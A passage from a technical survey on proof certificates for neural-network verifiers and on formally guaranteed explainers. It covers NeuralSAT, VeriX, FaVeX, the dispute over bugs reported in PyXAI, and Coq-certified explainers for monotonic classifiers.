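They tested it on 400 true robustness properties of 16 networks with up to 3,920 units, and allowed 1,000 seconds for solving, recording and checking together. NeuralSAT and the new checker completed 363 of the problems, while Marabou and its own checker completed 70. On convolutional networks, NeuralSAT and the new checker completed 177, and Marabou and its checker completed 1. The test compared whole systems, so it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the checkers and how much from NeuralSAT being a faster verifier.

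The certificates were fairly small. In its best configuration, NeuralSAT produced a mean of 95 leaves per problem (median 36), and α,β-CROWN produced a mean of 230 (median 180). However, NeuralSAT's leaves were harder to check, with a mean of 601 units that could still be on or off, compared with 414 for α,β-CROWN. The checker confirmed between 93.7% and 99.4% of the certificates across the configurations tested. Duong and colleagues attribute unsolved problems to the number and difficulty of the leaves.

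Leaving the constants out makes the certificate compact, but the checker then has to redo much of the verifier's work. Marabou's checker needs only simple arithmetic, whereas this one relies on the Gurobi solver. Duong and colleagues prove that their algorithm is correct if the solver is, and suggest using several solvers as a safeguard. They have not fully proved their Python code correct, but they examined it with CrossHair, a tool that explores a program's possible paths up to a certain depth.

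The bounds on each unit also have to be right, because they appear in the formula that Gurobi receives. Suppose x can be as large as 1 and someone falsely claims that ReLU(x) is always below 0.8. If the checker wrongly uses 0.5 as the upper bound on x, the formula forces the output to be at most 0.5. Gurobi then correctly finds no violation, and the checker confirms a false claim.

### Certificates for simplified networks

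Some verifiers save time by proving the property for a smaller, simplified version of the network. Since the original might behave differently, *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) proposes a certificate with two parts. One proves the property for the small network, and the other proves that the small network allows every output the original can produce.

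They use the method of CORA, a verifier that merges units with similar bounds. Suppose two units have outputs a and b, both between 0.4 and 0.5, and the next layer adds 2a − b to a sum. CORA can remove both units and add an unknown number between 0.3 and 0.6 instead, because 2a − b always lies in that range. The smaller network then has a range of possible outputs for each input, which always includes the original network's output. If no output in the range violates the property, the original output doesn't either.

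The range may be so wide that it includes a violation the original network can't produce. In that case the procedure makes the small network more detailed and tries again. It tries to produce a certificate only after a verifier has proved the property for the small network, so the search can use any verifier, including one that can't produce certificates. Elboher and colleagues expect the procedure to give smaller certificates, but they describe the paper as work in progress and leave the implementation and measurements for later.

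### Is the checker all that must be trusted?

Isac and colleagues propose treating the checker as the trusted part of the system. This is reasonable for the search, since a correct checker will reject any false answer caused by a bug in how the verifier splits cases or computes bounds. But the checker must also check the network and property the user intends.

Suppose the deployed unit computes ReLU(3x), but the program that translates the network file drops the 3. The proof tree for ReLU(x) is still valid, and the Imandra checker would accept it because its theorem is about the constraints at the root. But the deployed unit outputs 3 when x = 1, which violates the claim that y is below 2. Duong and colleagues' checker has an advantage because it reads the ONNX file itself. It could still misread the file in the same way as the verifier, especially since ONNX has no formal definition.

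Errors in the property are just as serious. A query in the VNN-LIB format describes a violation, so the user has to negate the property by hand. In an example from Cordeiro and colleagues, a one-line definition of robustness becomes a file of a couple of thousand lines. For a classifier of ten digits, a violation means that at least one of the nine wrong classes scores as high as the right one. If the user joins the nine conditions with "and" instead of "or", the verifier searches for an image on which all nine wrong classes score as high as the right one. It may correctly prove that no such image exists, and produce a valid certificate, even though the network misclassifies some of the images.

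A typing error in a query can even leave no inputs to check. If the query requires both x ≥ 2 and x ≤ 1, every claim about the output has a valid certificate, because the input constraints contradict each other. Requiring the user to supply one allowed input would catch this mistake with almost no extra work, but it wouldn't catch a query that confuses "and" with "or".

An exact checker doesn't remove the problem of rounding in the deployed network either.

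### Where certificates are still missing

None of these experiments found a wrong answer from a verifier. That is reassuring for the properties tested, but the experiments all used ReLU networks, and the false proofs that Zhou and colleagues found involved average pooling, tanh units and vision transformers. Certificates are least available for some of the networks on which verifiers are known to have failed. Marabou's certificates cover only functions made of straight pieces, which excludes tanh, and Duong and colleagues' checker doesn't yet support even residual networks, a common design in which some connections skip layers.

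Most competition results also come without certificates. Marabou, whose certificates are the most developed, did not enter VNN-COMP in 2026. In the competition report by Ladner and colleagues, neither α,β-CROWN nor ACT lists certificates among its features, and certificates for CORA have only been proposed, by Elboher and colleagues. The organisers describe requiring certificates as a long-term goal, but under the 2026 rules a proof earned the same score with or without one. If certificates were required, outsiders could check results such as ACT's on the vision transformers.

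## Formal explainers and the bugs reported in one of them

A formal explainer uses a solver or a network verifier to find features that guarantee a prediction. Unlike LIME, SHAP and Anchor, it offers a guarantee, which holds only if the formula, the solver and the explainer's own code are correct. In November 2025, four researchers reported that PyXAI, a formal explainer for tree-based models, had given incorrect explanations on most of the datasets they tested. PyXAI's developers accepted part of the report but disputed most of it.

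### Freeing features one at a time

The standard algorithm starts with every feature fixed at its value in the instance and frees the features one at a time. After freeing a feature, it calls a solver to check whether the prediction can now change. If so, it fixes the feature again. The features still fixed at the end form an abductive explanation.

For the loan applicant (1, 1, 1), who has an income, a property and a guarantor, the algorithm runs as follows.

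| Feature freed | Features still fixed | Counterexample | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Property, guarantor | (0, 1, 1) | Fix income again |
| Property | Income, guarantor | None | Leave property free |
| Guarantor | Income | (1, 0, 0) | Fix guarantor again |

The result is {1, 3}. If the algorithm tried the guarantor before the property, it would return {1, 2}, the other abductive explanation. One pass is enough because a feature the explanation needs is still needed after more features are freed.

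For a contrastive explanation, the algorithm starts with all features free and fixes them one at a time, as long as the prediction can still change. For the same applicant it can fix the income, because someone with only an income is refused. It can't also fix the property or the guarantor, because an income plus either one guarantees approval. Those two features stay free, so the explanation is {2, 3}.

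If the solver reports a counterexample that doesn't exist, the explainer keeps a feature it could have dropped, so the explanation is longer than necessary but still guarantees the prediction. If the solver wrongly reports that there is no counterexample, the explainer drops a feature that matters, and the guarantee is false. The second error is more harmful and, as with verifiers, harder to detect.

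Suppose the solver wrongly reports that a property and a guarantor are enough for approval. The algorithm then frees the income and never checks it again. Freeing either of the other two features can change the decision, so the algorithm keeps both and returns {2, 3}, which wrongly leaves out the applicant's income.

A later query may expose the mistake. When the algorithm frees the property, the solver might return the counterexample (0, 1, 1). This applicant has a property and a guarantor but is refused, which contradicts the earlier proof. The solver could just as well return (0, 0, 1), which contradicts no earlier proof. An explainer could check each new counterexample against its earlier proofs with very little extra computation, but this would catch only some false proofs.

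### Turning a random forest into a formula

A random forest is a collection of decision trees that vote on the class. *Rigorous Explanations for Tree Ensembles* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2026) uses a small forest that sorts irises into three species.

| Tree | Condition | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sepal length ≤ 5.55, sepal width ≤ 2.75 | Versicolor |
| 1 | Sepal length ≤ 5.55, sepal width > 2.75 | Setosa |
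| 1 | Sepal length > 5.55, petal width ≤ 1.55 | Versicolor |
| 1 | Sepal length > 5.55, petal width > 1.55 | Virginica |
| 2 | Petal width ≤ 0.75 | Setosa |
| 2 | Petal width > 0.75, petal length ≤ 4.75 | Versicolor |
| 2 | Petal width > 0.75, petal length > 4.75 | Virginica |
| 3 | Petal width ≤ 0.75 | Setosa |
| 3 | Petal width between 0.75 and 1.65 | Versicolor |
| 3 | Petal width > 1.65 | Virginica |

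Suppose a flower has sepal length 6.0, sepal width 3.5, petal length 1.4 and petal width 0.2. Tree 1 votes for versicolor and the other two for setosa, so the forest predicts setosa. Petal width alone guarantees this prediction, because a value of 0.2 makes trees 2 and 3 vote for setosa.

A SAT solver works with true/false variables, and the forest can be encoded in them because it only compares each measurement with a few thresholds. Petal width has three thresholds, which divide its range into four intervals, and all values within an interval get the same votes. The encoding has one variable for each comparison, such as "petal width ≤ 0.75". Each row of the table becomes a clause that makes the tree vote for the row's species if the row's conditions hold. Further clauses allow each tree exactly one vote and require a species other than setosa to win.

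The encoding also has to link the thresholds of each feature. A petal width of at most 0.75 is also at most 1.55 and at most 1.65, but the solver enforces this only if the formula includes it. For example, a flower with sepal length 6.0, petal length 5.0 and petal width 1.0 gets two votes for versicolor and one for virginica. Without the links, the solver could make "petal width ≤ 1.65" false but leave "petal width ≤ 1.55" true. Tree 3 would then switch to virginica, which would win, even though no number is both above 1.65 and at most 1.55. In some forests, an impossible combination like this is the only way to change the prediction. The explainer would then report a contrastive explanation for a change that cannot happen.

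The formula must also encode the right voting rule. In scikit-learn, each tree can split its vote by giving every class a probability, and the forest averages these probabilities. Izza and colleagues print them for the same three trees. Under simple voting, a flower with sepal length 5, sepal width 3, petal length 5 and petal width 1 gets one vote for each species, and their tie rule picks setosa because it comes first in the list of classes. Adding up the probabilities instead gives 1.00 for setosa, 1.07 for versicolor and 0.93 for virginica, so the scikit-learn forest predicts versicolor. An explainer that assumed simple voting would explain why the flower was classified as setosa, which the scikit-learn forest didn't predict.

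### How a tie can make an explanation wrong

In the encoding by Izza and colleagues, ties go to the lower-numbered class. A lower-numbered class therefore needs at least as many votes as the predicted class to replace it, while a higher-numbered class needs at least one more. A mistake of one vote in this condition can make an explanation wrong.

A forest of four small trees can also represent the loan classifier. Two approve anyone with an income, one approves anyone with a property, and one approves anyone with a guarantor. If a tie means refusal, approval requires three votes, and the forest's decisions match the loan network's for all eight applicants.

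Now suppose the explainer treats a tie as an approval. For the applicant (1, 1, 1), it first frees the income. The property and the guarantor still ensure two votes, which the explainer counts as an approval, so it drops the income. It then has to keep the other two features and returns {2, 3}. But the real forest refuses (0, 1, 1). The solver answered correctly, but for a forest that approves ties.

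This condition is easy to get wrong even on paper. Suppose a forest has n trees and two classes, 0 and 1, and predicts class 1. Class 0 wins if it gets at least half the votes. Izza and colleagues print this threshold as n/2 rounded down, which is correct only when n is even. With three trees, the formula gives 1, but class 0 needs two votes to win. A programmer who copied the formula would get false counterexamples for forests with an odd number of trees, and abductive explanations with unnecessary features.

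### Boosted trees and the cost of explaining

Boosted trees add to the classes' scores instead of voting. Izza and colleagues give an example with two trees per species and a flower whose petal length is 1.4. When only petal length is fixed, setosa's score stays at 0.723 and virginica's at −0.416. Versicolor's score can rise to at most 0.361 + 0.280 = 0.641, so petal length alone guarantees the prediction of setosa.

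For larger models they use a MaxSAT solver, which looks for a solution that satisfies all the required clauses and has the highest possible total weight. It can search for the input that most favours a rival class. If the model still doesn't predict the rival class for that input, no counterexample exists.

Izza and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, even deciding whether a given set of features is an abductive explanation of a forest's prediction is harder than an NP-complete problem. But solvers handle forests and boosted trees well in practice. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) uses boosted models with 50 trees per class, whose formulas have up to 10,183 variables and 102,611 clauses. *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026), a set of slides by Marques-Silva, lists forests and boosted trees as hard to explain in theory but manageable in practice.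 Neural networks are hard to explain both in theory and in practice.

### VeriX and neural networks

The first experiments with abductive explanations of neural networks, in 2019, used a single hidden layer of 15 or 20 units. In 2026, Marques-Silva saw no improvement since for explanations that allow the free features to take any value. The networks in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* have hidden layers of 16 and 8 units, and at most 1,121 weights and biases.

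Researchers have made more progress by limiting how far the free features can change. In *VERIX*, Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022) let each free pixel change by at most ε. Checking whether a pixel can be freed without changing the prediction is then a local robustness problem in which only some pixels can change, so an existing network verifier can solve it. Their tool, VeriX, calls the verifier Marabou once for each pixel. If freeing the pixel could change the prediction, Marabou returns an altered image that does so.

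Wu and colleagues prove two theorems about the algorithm. If the verifier is sound, fixing the pixels in the explanation guarantees that the prediction stays the same when the others change by up to ε. If the verifier is also complete, removing any single pixel from the explanation would break this guarantee. A sound but incomplete verifier can therefore make explanations longer than necessary, but the guarantee still holds.

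On handwritten digits with ε set to 5%, the average VeriX explanation computed with Marabou had 181 of the 784 pixels and took 175 seconds to compute. With DeepPoly, a faster but incomplete method, it had 331 pixels and took 106 seconds. VeriX frees the pixels with the least influence on the network's output first. Using a random order instead raised the average with Marabou from 181 pixels to 294.

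The explanations include some of the black background. Recognising a 2, for example, also depends on certain pixels not being white, since white pixels there could turn the digit into a 0 or a 3.

The choice of ε affects what the explanation means. For one image of a 0, every pixel became irrelevant at ε = 1%, because no change that small could alter the prediction. Irrelevance here means only that the network was robust to such changes, not that it ignored the image, so an explanation of this kind is incomplete without its ε.

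The guarantee requires a sound verifier, but the 2023 version of Marabou gave 29 false proofs on SoundnessBench. VeriX explained different networks, so these false proofs don't show that any of its explanations was wrong. Still, explaining one digit requires 784 answers from the verifier, and a single false proof can remove a pixel that matters from the explanation. The guarantee also covers only the network that the verifier analyses, so rounding in the deployed network can break it.

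### Faster successors

*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) presents FaVeX, a tool designed to reduce the work. Like VeriX+, an earlier successor to VeriX, FaVeX first tries to free many pixels with one query and halves the group if the query fails. Once it reaches a single pixel that it can't free, it switches to testing pixels one by one. It also starts each search for a counterexample from the most promising image found in the previous search.

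The table shows average times for handwritten digits. The slower method tests one pixel at a time, as VeriX does, but uses the same verifier as FaVeX.

| Network | ReLU units | ε | Images | One pixel at a time | FaVeX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 20 | 0.1 | 100 | 183 s | 21 s |
| Fully connected | 100 | 0.2 | 100 | 243 s | 48 s |
| Convolutional, 3 layers | About 25,000 | 0.25 | 10 | 1,165 s | 613 s |
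| Convolutional, 7 layers | About 230,000 | 0.25 | 3 | 7,980 s | 4,447 s |

The two large networks required a weaker kind of explanation because the verifier often ran out of time. VeriX's method keeps a pixel fixed if its query times out, which is safe but uninformative. On the largest network, explanations averaged 452 pixels and took about four hours per image, and the verifier found no counterexample for any of those pixels.

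FaVeX instead puts such pixels in a separate group of "unknowns" and lets them vary in later queries, which makes counterexamples easier to find. The average explanation then had 457 pixels, of which 207 had a counterexample and 249 were unknown. Fixing both groups still guarantees the prediction. But the 207 pixels may not all be essential, because the unknown pixels could also change in each counterexample and might have changed the prediction by themselves.

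Some of these shortcuts increase the damage a bug could do. A false proof for a group of pixels removes the whole group. FaVeX can also save the pieces into which the verifier split one query and start the next query from them. If a piece is missing, the next proof has a gap. The pseudocode by De Palma and colleagues does not save the piece being examined when time runs out. This is harmless in their implementation, which never reuses pieces from a query that timed out, but it would matter to a programmer who followed only the pseudocode.

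Other projects reduce the computation in different ways. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) lets a verifier reuse what it learned from earlier queries, since successive queries differ only in which features are fixed. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) works with simplified versions of the network and adds detail when necessary. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) covers models that give each feature its own small network, for which the number of queries grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. The paper acknowledges that verification does not yet scale to state-of-the-art models, and that even complete verifiers have timeouts and numerical tolerances.

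*Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) presents ViTaX, which lets the user name one dangerous mistake, such as reading a stop sign as a 60 km/h sign. ViTaX ranks the pixels by how strongly they push the network towards that mistake, then uses binary search to find how many of the top pixels can change by ε without causing it. The guarantee is about the pixels that change, whereas a VeriX guarantee is about the pixels that stay fixed. It also covers only the named mistake, so the same changes might still make the network read the stop sign as some third sign.

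### The report on PyXAI

In 2024, Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues presented *PyXAI*, a library that explains decision trees, random forests and boosted trees. They wrote that using the model itself ensures faithful explanations. PyXAI's home page contrasts the library with LIME and SHAP and cites work by Marques-Silva, Huang and Ignatiev on the flaws of those methods.

These three researchers and Yacine Izza then examined PyXAI in *Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers*. They checked its output against the standard definitions, in which an explanation is a set of features. Their tables give separate counts for abductive explanations that fail to guarantee the prediction, abductive explanations that guarantee it but contain an unnecessary feature, and contrastive explanations with unnecessary features.

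One solver call can check whether an abductive explanation guarantees the prediction, as with Anchor's explanations. One more call per feature shows whether the guarantee still holds without that feature. A report that a feature is unnecessary is hard to confirm, because the proof comes from the critics' own solver and encoding. The report also depends on what "unnecessary" means, which became the main point of dispute.

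PyXAI's developers confirmed one bug. Their code didn't properly apply the rule for ties in forests with two classes, so some explanations were wrong. They fixed it, and PyXAI's *Release Notes* list the fix under version 1.1.1.

The developers say that the affected cases seem infrequent and would probably be rarer in forests with more trees. This is plausible but not obvious, because the algorithm frees features until the worst possible vote is close to the threshold, so ties matter more for explanations than for ordinary predictions.

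### Features or conditions

The developers attribute most of the other discrepancies to a difference in definitions. PyXAI builds its explanations from the conditions that the trees test, such as "A > 5", and not from the exact feature values. They illustrate this with a forest that decides whether a patient can receive a medication. A is the patient's age, and B is 1 if the patient has had a certain vaccine. The forest says yes exactly when

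(A > 5 and A ≤ 30) or (A > 5 and B = 0).

The patient (25, 0) is 25 years old and unvaccinated, so the answer is yes. Under the standard definition, the only abductive explanation is {A}. An age of exactly 25 satisfies the first bracket whatever B is, but B = 0 alone isn't enough, because the patient could be 3 years old.

PyXAI's definition starts from the three conditions that this patient satisfies: A > 5, A ≤ 30 and B = 0. Two minimal sets of these conditions guarantee a yes, {A > 5, A ≤ 30} and {A > 5, B = 0}. The condition A > 5 isn't enough by itself, because the forest outputs no for a vaccinated 40-year-old.

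The contrastive explanations differ too.

| | Standard definition | PyXAI's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Abductive | {A} | {A > 5, A ≤ 30} and {A > 5, B = 0} |
| Contrastive | {A} | {A > 5} and {A ≤ 30, B = 0} |

With PyXAI's definition, the decision changes if the patient is at most 5 years old, or is over 30 and vaccinated. In both columns, the abductive and contrastive explanations are each other's minimal hitting sets, so the duality theorem can't show which definition is better.

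The developers argue that their definition is more useful for finding faults in a model. A doctor who knows that children must not receive the medication can see that a rule starting at age 5 is dangerous, but not if the explanation says only that the patient's age of 25 determined the result. That is a good reason to show the conditions. The standard definition has the advantage of showing that this patient's vaccination status made no difference once the exact age was known.

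PyXAI also offers explanations that are not always minimal for the forest, even over conditions. PyXAI's *Majoritary Reasons* defines a majoritary reason as a minimal set of conditions that guarantees the votes of some particular majority of the trees. Suppose one tree votes yes if x₁ = 1, another if x₂ = 1 and another if x₂ = 0. Fixing x₁ = 1 guarantees two yes votes, because exactly one of the other trees also votes yes. But for the input (1, 1), the majoritary reason is {x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1}, because no two particular trees are certain to vote yes unless x₂ is fixed too. Anyone testing PyXAI therefore has to know which kind of explanation was requested.

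### Which charges are code faults

If a set of conditions guarantees the prediction, fixing the features in those conditions at their exact values guarantees it too, because those values satisfy the conditions. The difference between the two definitions therefore can't account for an abductive explanation that fails to guarantee the prediction. Every such case is a real error, and the confirmed bug is of this kind.

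The critics would count unnecessary features in an explanation as errors even if PyXAI's code worked perfectly. For example, the set {A > 5, B = 0} is minimal over conditions, but it involves both A and B, and A alone would be enough under the standard definition. Likewise, the contrastive explanation {A ≤ 30, B = 0} involves both features, although changing A alone can change the decision.

The critics also say that some of PyXAI's contrastive explanations are false under either definition. In one example, PyXAI reported that changing only feature 1, so that x₁ ≤ 6.5 became false, could change a forest's prediction. The developers reply that when PyXAI uses the domain theory, the clauses that state how the conditions are connected, it instead returns a change to feature 7, which they say is correct. They give the same reply to a similar example with boosted trees.

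| Charge | Developers' reply | Where the problem lies |
|---|---|---|
| Some abductive explanations don't guarantee the prediction | Confirmed a bug in the handling of ties and fixed it | Implementation |
| Explanations contain unnecessary features | PyXAI minimises over conditions, not features | Disputed specification |
| Some contrastive explanations can't change the prediction | The test left out the domain theory | Formula without the links between conditions |

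The reply about the domain theory is only partly convincing. Some domain theories contain facts about a dataset, such as which combinations of features are possible, and a user may reasonably leave those out. But the links between thresholds on a single numerical feature are always true, and Izza and colleagues include them in every formula. If PyXAI can run without them, users can get false explanations without any warning, which makes the design unsafe even if the code does what its developers intended.

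The patient example shows that a difference in definitions can cause discrepancies like these, but not that it caused all of them. To find out, someone would have to repeat the tests with PyXAI's own definition and the domain theory switched on. The developers say that the right definitions change the results "a lot", but their reply gives no new counts.

Another explainer could also provide an independent check. *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* (2026) compares such a tool with PyXAI on 20 datasets. For forests, the new tool finished searching for one contrastive explanation in every case, while PyXAI finished in 60.8%. The new tool finished searching for all contrastive explanations in 6.4% of cases, while PyXAI finished in 42.6%. These figures measure speed, not correctness. Where both tools finish and use the same definition, comparing their complete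 lists of explanations would be a useful differential test.

### After the dispute

The critics have not withdrawn their conclusion. In July 2026, Marques-Silva cited the PyXAI study as evidence that publicly available logic-based explainers can have bugs. The confirmed bug is enough to support that claim, so the claim doesn't answer the developers' argument about definitions. Marques-Silva also notes that explanations can use relations other than equality, and the developers point out that some of the critics have worked on more general explanations. Both sides therefore accept that an explanation can give a range for a feature instead of a single value, but they disagree about which definition a fair test of PyXAI should use.

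Version 2.0.0 of PyXAI later fixed errors unrelated to definitions. One involved XGBoost, a widely used library for boosted trees, which adds a starting value called the base score to the trees' total. Newer versions store this value differently, and PyXAI gave incorrect predictions and explanations for models from those versions. PyXAI had supported XGBoost only up to version 1.7.3. Another fix corrected the handling of discrete features in models from LightGBM, a similar library.

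The XGBoost error resembles the miscopied bias in the loan network. With two classes, XGBoost converts a base score p into ln(p/(1 − p)) before adding it to the trees' outputs, so a base score of 0.2 becomes −1.39. If the trees add up to 1, the correct total is −0.39 and the model predicts the negative class, but an explainer that left out the base score would compute a total of 1 and explain a positive prediction. Comparing the explainer's predictions with XGBoost's own on a few hundred inputs would probably reveal such an error without a solver.

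## Certified explainers and what must still be trusted

Marques-Silva argued in 2026 that the guarantees of logic-based explanation matter only if someone can check the explainers for bugs. The most thorough check is to prove an explainer correct in a proof assistant. Researchers began with monotonic classifiers because their explainers don't need a solver.

### Explaining a monotonic classifier

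A classifier is monotonic if raising a feature never lowers the class. This requires an order on the classes as well as on each feature's values. In symbols,

a ≤ b implies κ(a) ≤ κ(b),

where a ≤ b means that no feature is larger in a than in b. The loan classifier is monotonic because its weights (2, 1 and 1) are all positive, so gaining an income, a property or a guarantor can only raise an applicant's score.

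The algorithm in *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers* frees features one at a time, like the solver-based algorithm, but replaces each solver call with two runs of the model. It keeps a low input and a high input, both starting as copies of the instance. To free a feature, it sets the feature to its lowest possible value in the low input and its highest in the high input. If the model assigns both inputs the same class, the feature stays free. Otherwise the algorithm restores the feature's original value in both.

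For the applicant (1, 1, 1), it runs as follows.

| Feature freed | Low input | High input | Classes | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | (0, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | 0 and 1 | Fix income again |
| Property | (1, 0, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | 1 and 1 | Leave property free |
| Guarantor | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1) | 0 and 1 | Fix guarantor again |

The result is {1, 3}, which the solver-based algorithm also found.

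The fixed features guarantee the prediction. Any input that agrees with the applicant on them lies between the final low and high inputs, so by monotonicity its class lies between theirs. Those two classes are equal, so the prediction can't change. As with the solver-based algorithm, one pass is enough to leave no unnecessary feature.

Each feature takes at most two runs of the model, so explaining a decision based on 100 features takes at most 200 runs. VeriX, by contrast, needs a slow verification query for each feature.

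The algorithm doesn't need a formula for the model either. One example in the paper is a grading rule that gives an A for a score of at least 9, where the score is

max(0.3 × quiz + 0.6 × exam + 0.1 × homework, project).

A student with 10 for the quiz, 10 for the exam, 5 for homework and no project scores 9.5. Lowering the quiz mark to 0 gives 6.5, a C, and lowering the exam mark to 0 gives 3.5, an E. Lowering the homework mark to 0 gives exactly 9, still an A, so the explanation is {quiz, exam}. If the deployed program required more than 9 for an A, homework would belong in the explanation too. An explainer that runs the program would get this right, but one that uses a hand-copied formula might not.

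### The Coq proof and the extracted program

Hurault and Marques-Silva presented *Certified Logic-Based Explainable AI* at a conference in July 2023. They used Coq to prove that the algorithms for explaining monotonic classifiers are correct, and obtained a working explainer from the proofs.

They also proved that the algorithms work for a larger family, which they call stable classifiers. This extension is probably possible because the argument above needs only one consequence of monotonicity: if a ≤ b and both inputs have the same class, every input between them has that class too. A classifier whose class only falls as the features rise also has this property, even though it is not monotonic by the definition above.

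Extraction turns a Coq development into an ordinary program. A function in Coq can return a set of features together with a proof that the set is an abductive explanation. Extraction discards the proof, which has no effect on the computation, and translates the rest into a language such as OCaml. The method is well established and is the subject of Letouzey's (2004) doctoral thesis, *Certified functional programming*.

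The program comes from the same definitions that the theorem describes, so nobody has to rewrite the algorithm by hand, a step in which a programmer could mistakenly test each feature against the full set instead of the remaining features. Hurault and Marques-Silva report that their experiments show the approach is scalable. This is plausible because the algorithm does little besides run the classifier.

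### Listing every explanation

One explanation may not be enough, since the applicant (1, 1, 1) might want to know that {1, 2} also guarantees the approval. *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers* lists all explanations using a SAT solver, which proposes sets of features to free. If freeing the proposed set can't change the class, the features left fixed contain an abductive explanation. If it can, the proposed set contains a contrastive one. Either way, the algorithm finds a minimal explanation and adds a rule that stops the solver from leading it to the same one again.

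| Features the solver proposes to free | Low and high classes | Explanation found | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 and 1 | Abductive {1, 3} | Free 1 or 3 |
| {1} | 0 and 1 | Contrastive {1} | Keep 1 fixed |
| {3} | 1 and 1 | Abductive {1, 2} | Free 1 or 2 |
| {2, 3} | 0 and 1 | Contrastive {2, 3} | Keep 2 or 3 fixed |

The four rules contradict each other, so the fifth solver call returns "unsatisfiable" and the list is complete. The method uses one solver call per explanation plus this last one, and the classifier still takes most of the running time. However, the number of explanations can grow exponentially with the number of features.

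In *Certified Enumeration of AI Explanations*, Contet, Defourné and Hurault (2025) worked on certifying this task, again for monotonic classifiers. Claiming that a list of explanations is complete is stronger than claiming that a single explanation is correct. If a solver wrongly returned "unsatisfiable" after the second row, the list would omit {1, 2} and {2, 3}, even though both explanations already found would be correct.

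The duality theorem can be used to detect such omissions. Suppose every explanation on the two lists is genuine, and the listed abductive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the listed contrastive ones. Any abductive explanation X must hit every contrastive explanation, including the listed ones, so X contains a listed abductive explanation. Since X is minimal, it must equal that explanation, so the abductive list is complete. The contrastive explanations are the minimal hitting sets of the abductive ones, so the contrastive list is also complete if it contains all of these sets. After the second row of the table, the only minimal hitting set of {1} is {1}, not {1, 3}, so something is missing.

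### An unfinished explainer for random forests

In 2024, the only certified explainers Marques-Silva could cite were for monotonic classifiers. Random forests aren't necessarily monotonic, so an explainer for them has to reason about the trees.

*Formally Certified Random Forest Explainer*, by the developer rozlynd, describes a project to do this in Coq and extract the result to OCaml. The project uses Marques-Silva's definitions of abductive and contrastive explanations. It is unfinished, and so far the extracted program only evaluates a forest written into the source code.

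The program uses OCaml's built-in floating-point numbers. Rounding is less of a problem for a forest than for a neural network, because a tree only compares features with thresholds, and comparing two stored numbers involves no rounding. Forests that average probabilities still have to add them up, which involves rounding. A solver-based version would also require either proving the solver correct or checking a certificate for each "unsatisfiable" answer.

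### The premises of a correct explanation

An explanation is right about a deployed model if five premises hold. The Coq proof establishes only some of them.

| Premise | Status after the Coq proof |
|---|---|
| The representation matches the deployed model | Assumed |
| The definition fits the user's question | Assumed |
| The algorithm meets the definition | Proved for monotonic and stable classifiers |
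| The code follows the algorithm | Covered by extraction, except for code written by hand |
| The compiler and hardware preserve the code | Assumed |

The monotonic algorithm can run the deployed program itself, which avoids errors in translating the model into logic, such as a miscopied bias. Rounding is also less of a threat than in the earlier examples, because it never reverses the order of two numbers. If a network's weights are all positive or zero and it always adds in the same order, it stays monotonic in floating-point arithmetic. But someone still has to tell the explainer the range of each feature. If an applicant can have two guarantors and the explainer's settings allow only one, the guarantee doesn't cover applicants with two.

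Marques-Silva also discusses explaining a complex model through a simpler surrogate that approximates it, and considers it unclear how rigorous such explanations are. An explainer proved correct would explain the surrogate correctly, but the deployed model's outputs might differ from the surrogate's.

Whether the definition fits the question depends partly on which inputs can occur. If guarantors only back people with an income, then having a guarantor is enough for approval, and the income in {1, 3} is unnecessary. The certified program would still return {1, 3}, because its theorem covers all eight combinations, including the two impossible ones. *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (2024) points out that the usual definitions implicitly treat features as independent, although constraints between them are common in real applications. Ignoring these constraints can produce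 superfluous explanations.

The code premise has an exception because some of the program usually has to be written by hand, for example to read the applicant's data and print the answer. Slides from the University of Washington on Verdi, a distributed system proved in Coq, list what its users must trust: a thin outer layer of handwritten code, Coq, OCaml and the operating system. Users of a certified explainer extracted to OCaml must trust much the same things.

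### What happens when a classifier isn't monotonic

The theorem assumes that the classifier is monotonic, and the algorithm can't detect when this is false. Suppose a classifier has one feature with the values 0, 1 and 2, and it predicts class 1 when the feature is 0 or 2 but class 0 when it is 1. To explain the prediction for 2, the algorithm compares the lowest and highest values, finds that both give class 1, and frees the feature. It returns the empty set, which would mean that every input gets class 1. The middle value is a counterexample, but the algorithm never runs the model on it.

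This doesn't contradict the Coq theorem, which covers neither this classifier nor any other that breaks its assumption.

A more likely mistake is to record a feature in the wrong direction. Suppose a bank approves applicants who have an income and no debt, and records income and debt each as 1 if present. The bank refuses an applicant who has both, (1, 1). When the algorithm frees the income, it compares (0, 1) with (1, 1), and both are refusals. When it also frees the debt, it compares (0, 0) with (1, 1), and both are again refusals. It therefore returns the empty set, although the bank would approve the same applicant without the debt. If the bank recorded "no debt" as 1 instead, the classifier would be monotonic and the algorithm would correctly return the debt feature.

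If the algorithm wrongly assumes that a classifier is monotonic, its explanation can omit features that matter, which is more harmful than including unnecessary ones. The explanation never includes unnecessary features, because the algorithm keeps a feature only after finding a real counterexample, which shows that the feature is needed whether or not the classifier is monotonic.

For some models, monotonicity is easy to prove. A ReLU network is monotonic if its weights are all nonnegative, whatever the signs of its biases. For a black box, a developer can only search for violations, meaning pairs of inputs a ≤ b where a gets the higher class.

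### Bugs in verified software

Few people have looked for bugs in certified explainers, but researchers have tested other software with machine-checked proofs.

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) built Csmith, which generates random C programs that each have only one correct result, and used it for differential testing of several compilers. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested both crashed and silently produced wrong code on valid programs.

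One of these compilers was CompCert, most of which has been verified in Coq. Yang and colleagues found six wrong-code bugs in its unverified front end. One concerned the C expression −1 <= (1 && x). The part in brackets is always 0 or 1, so the whole expression should be true, but the compiled program returned false.

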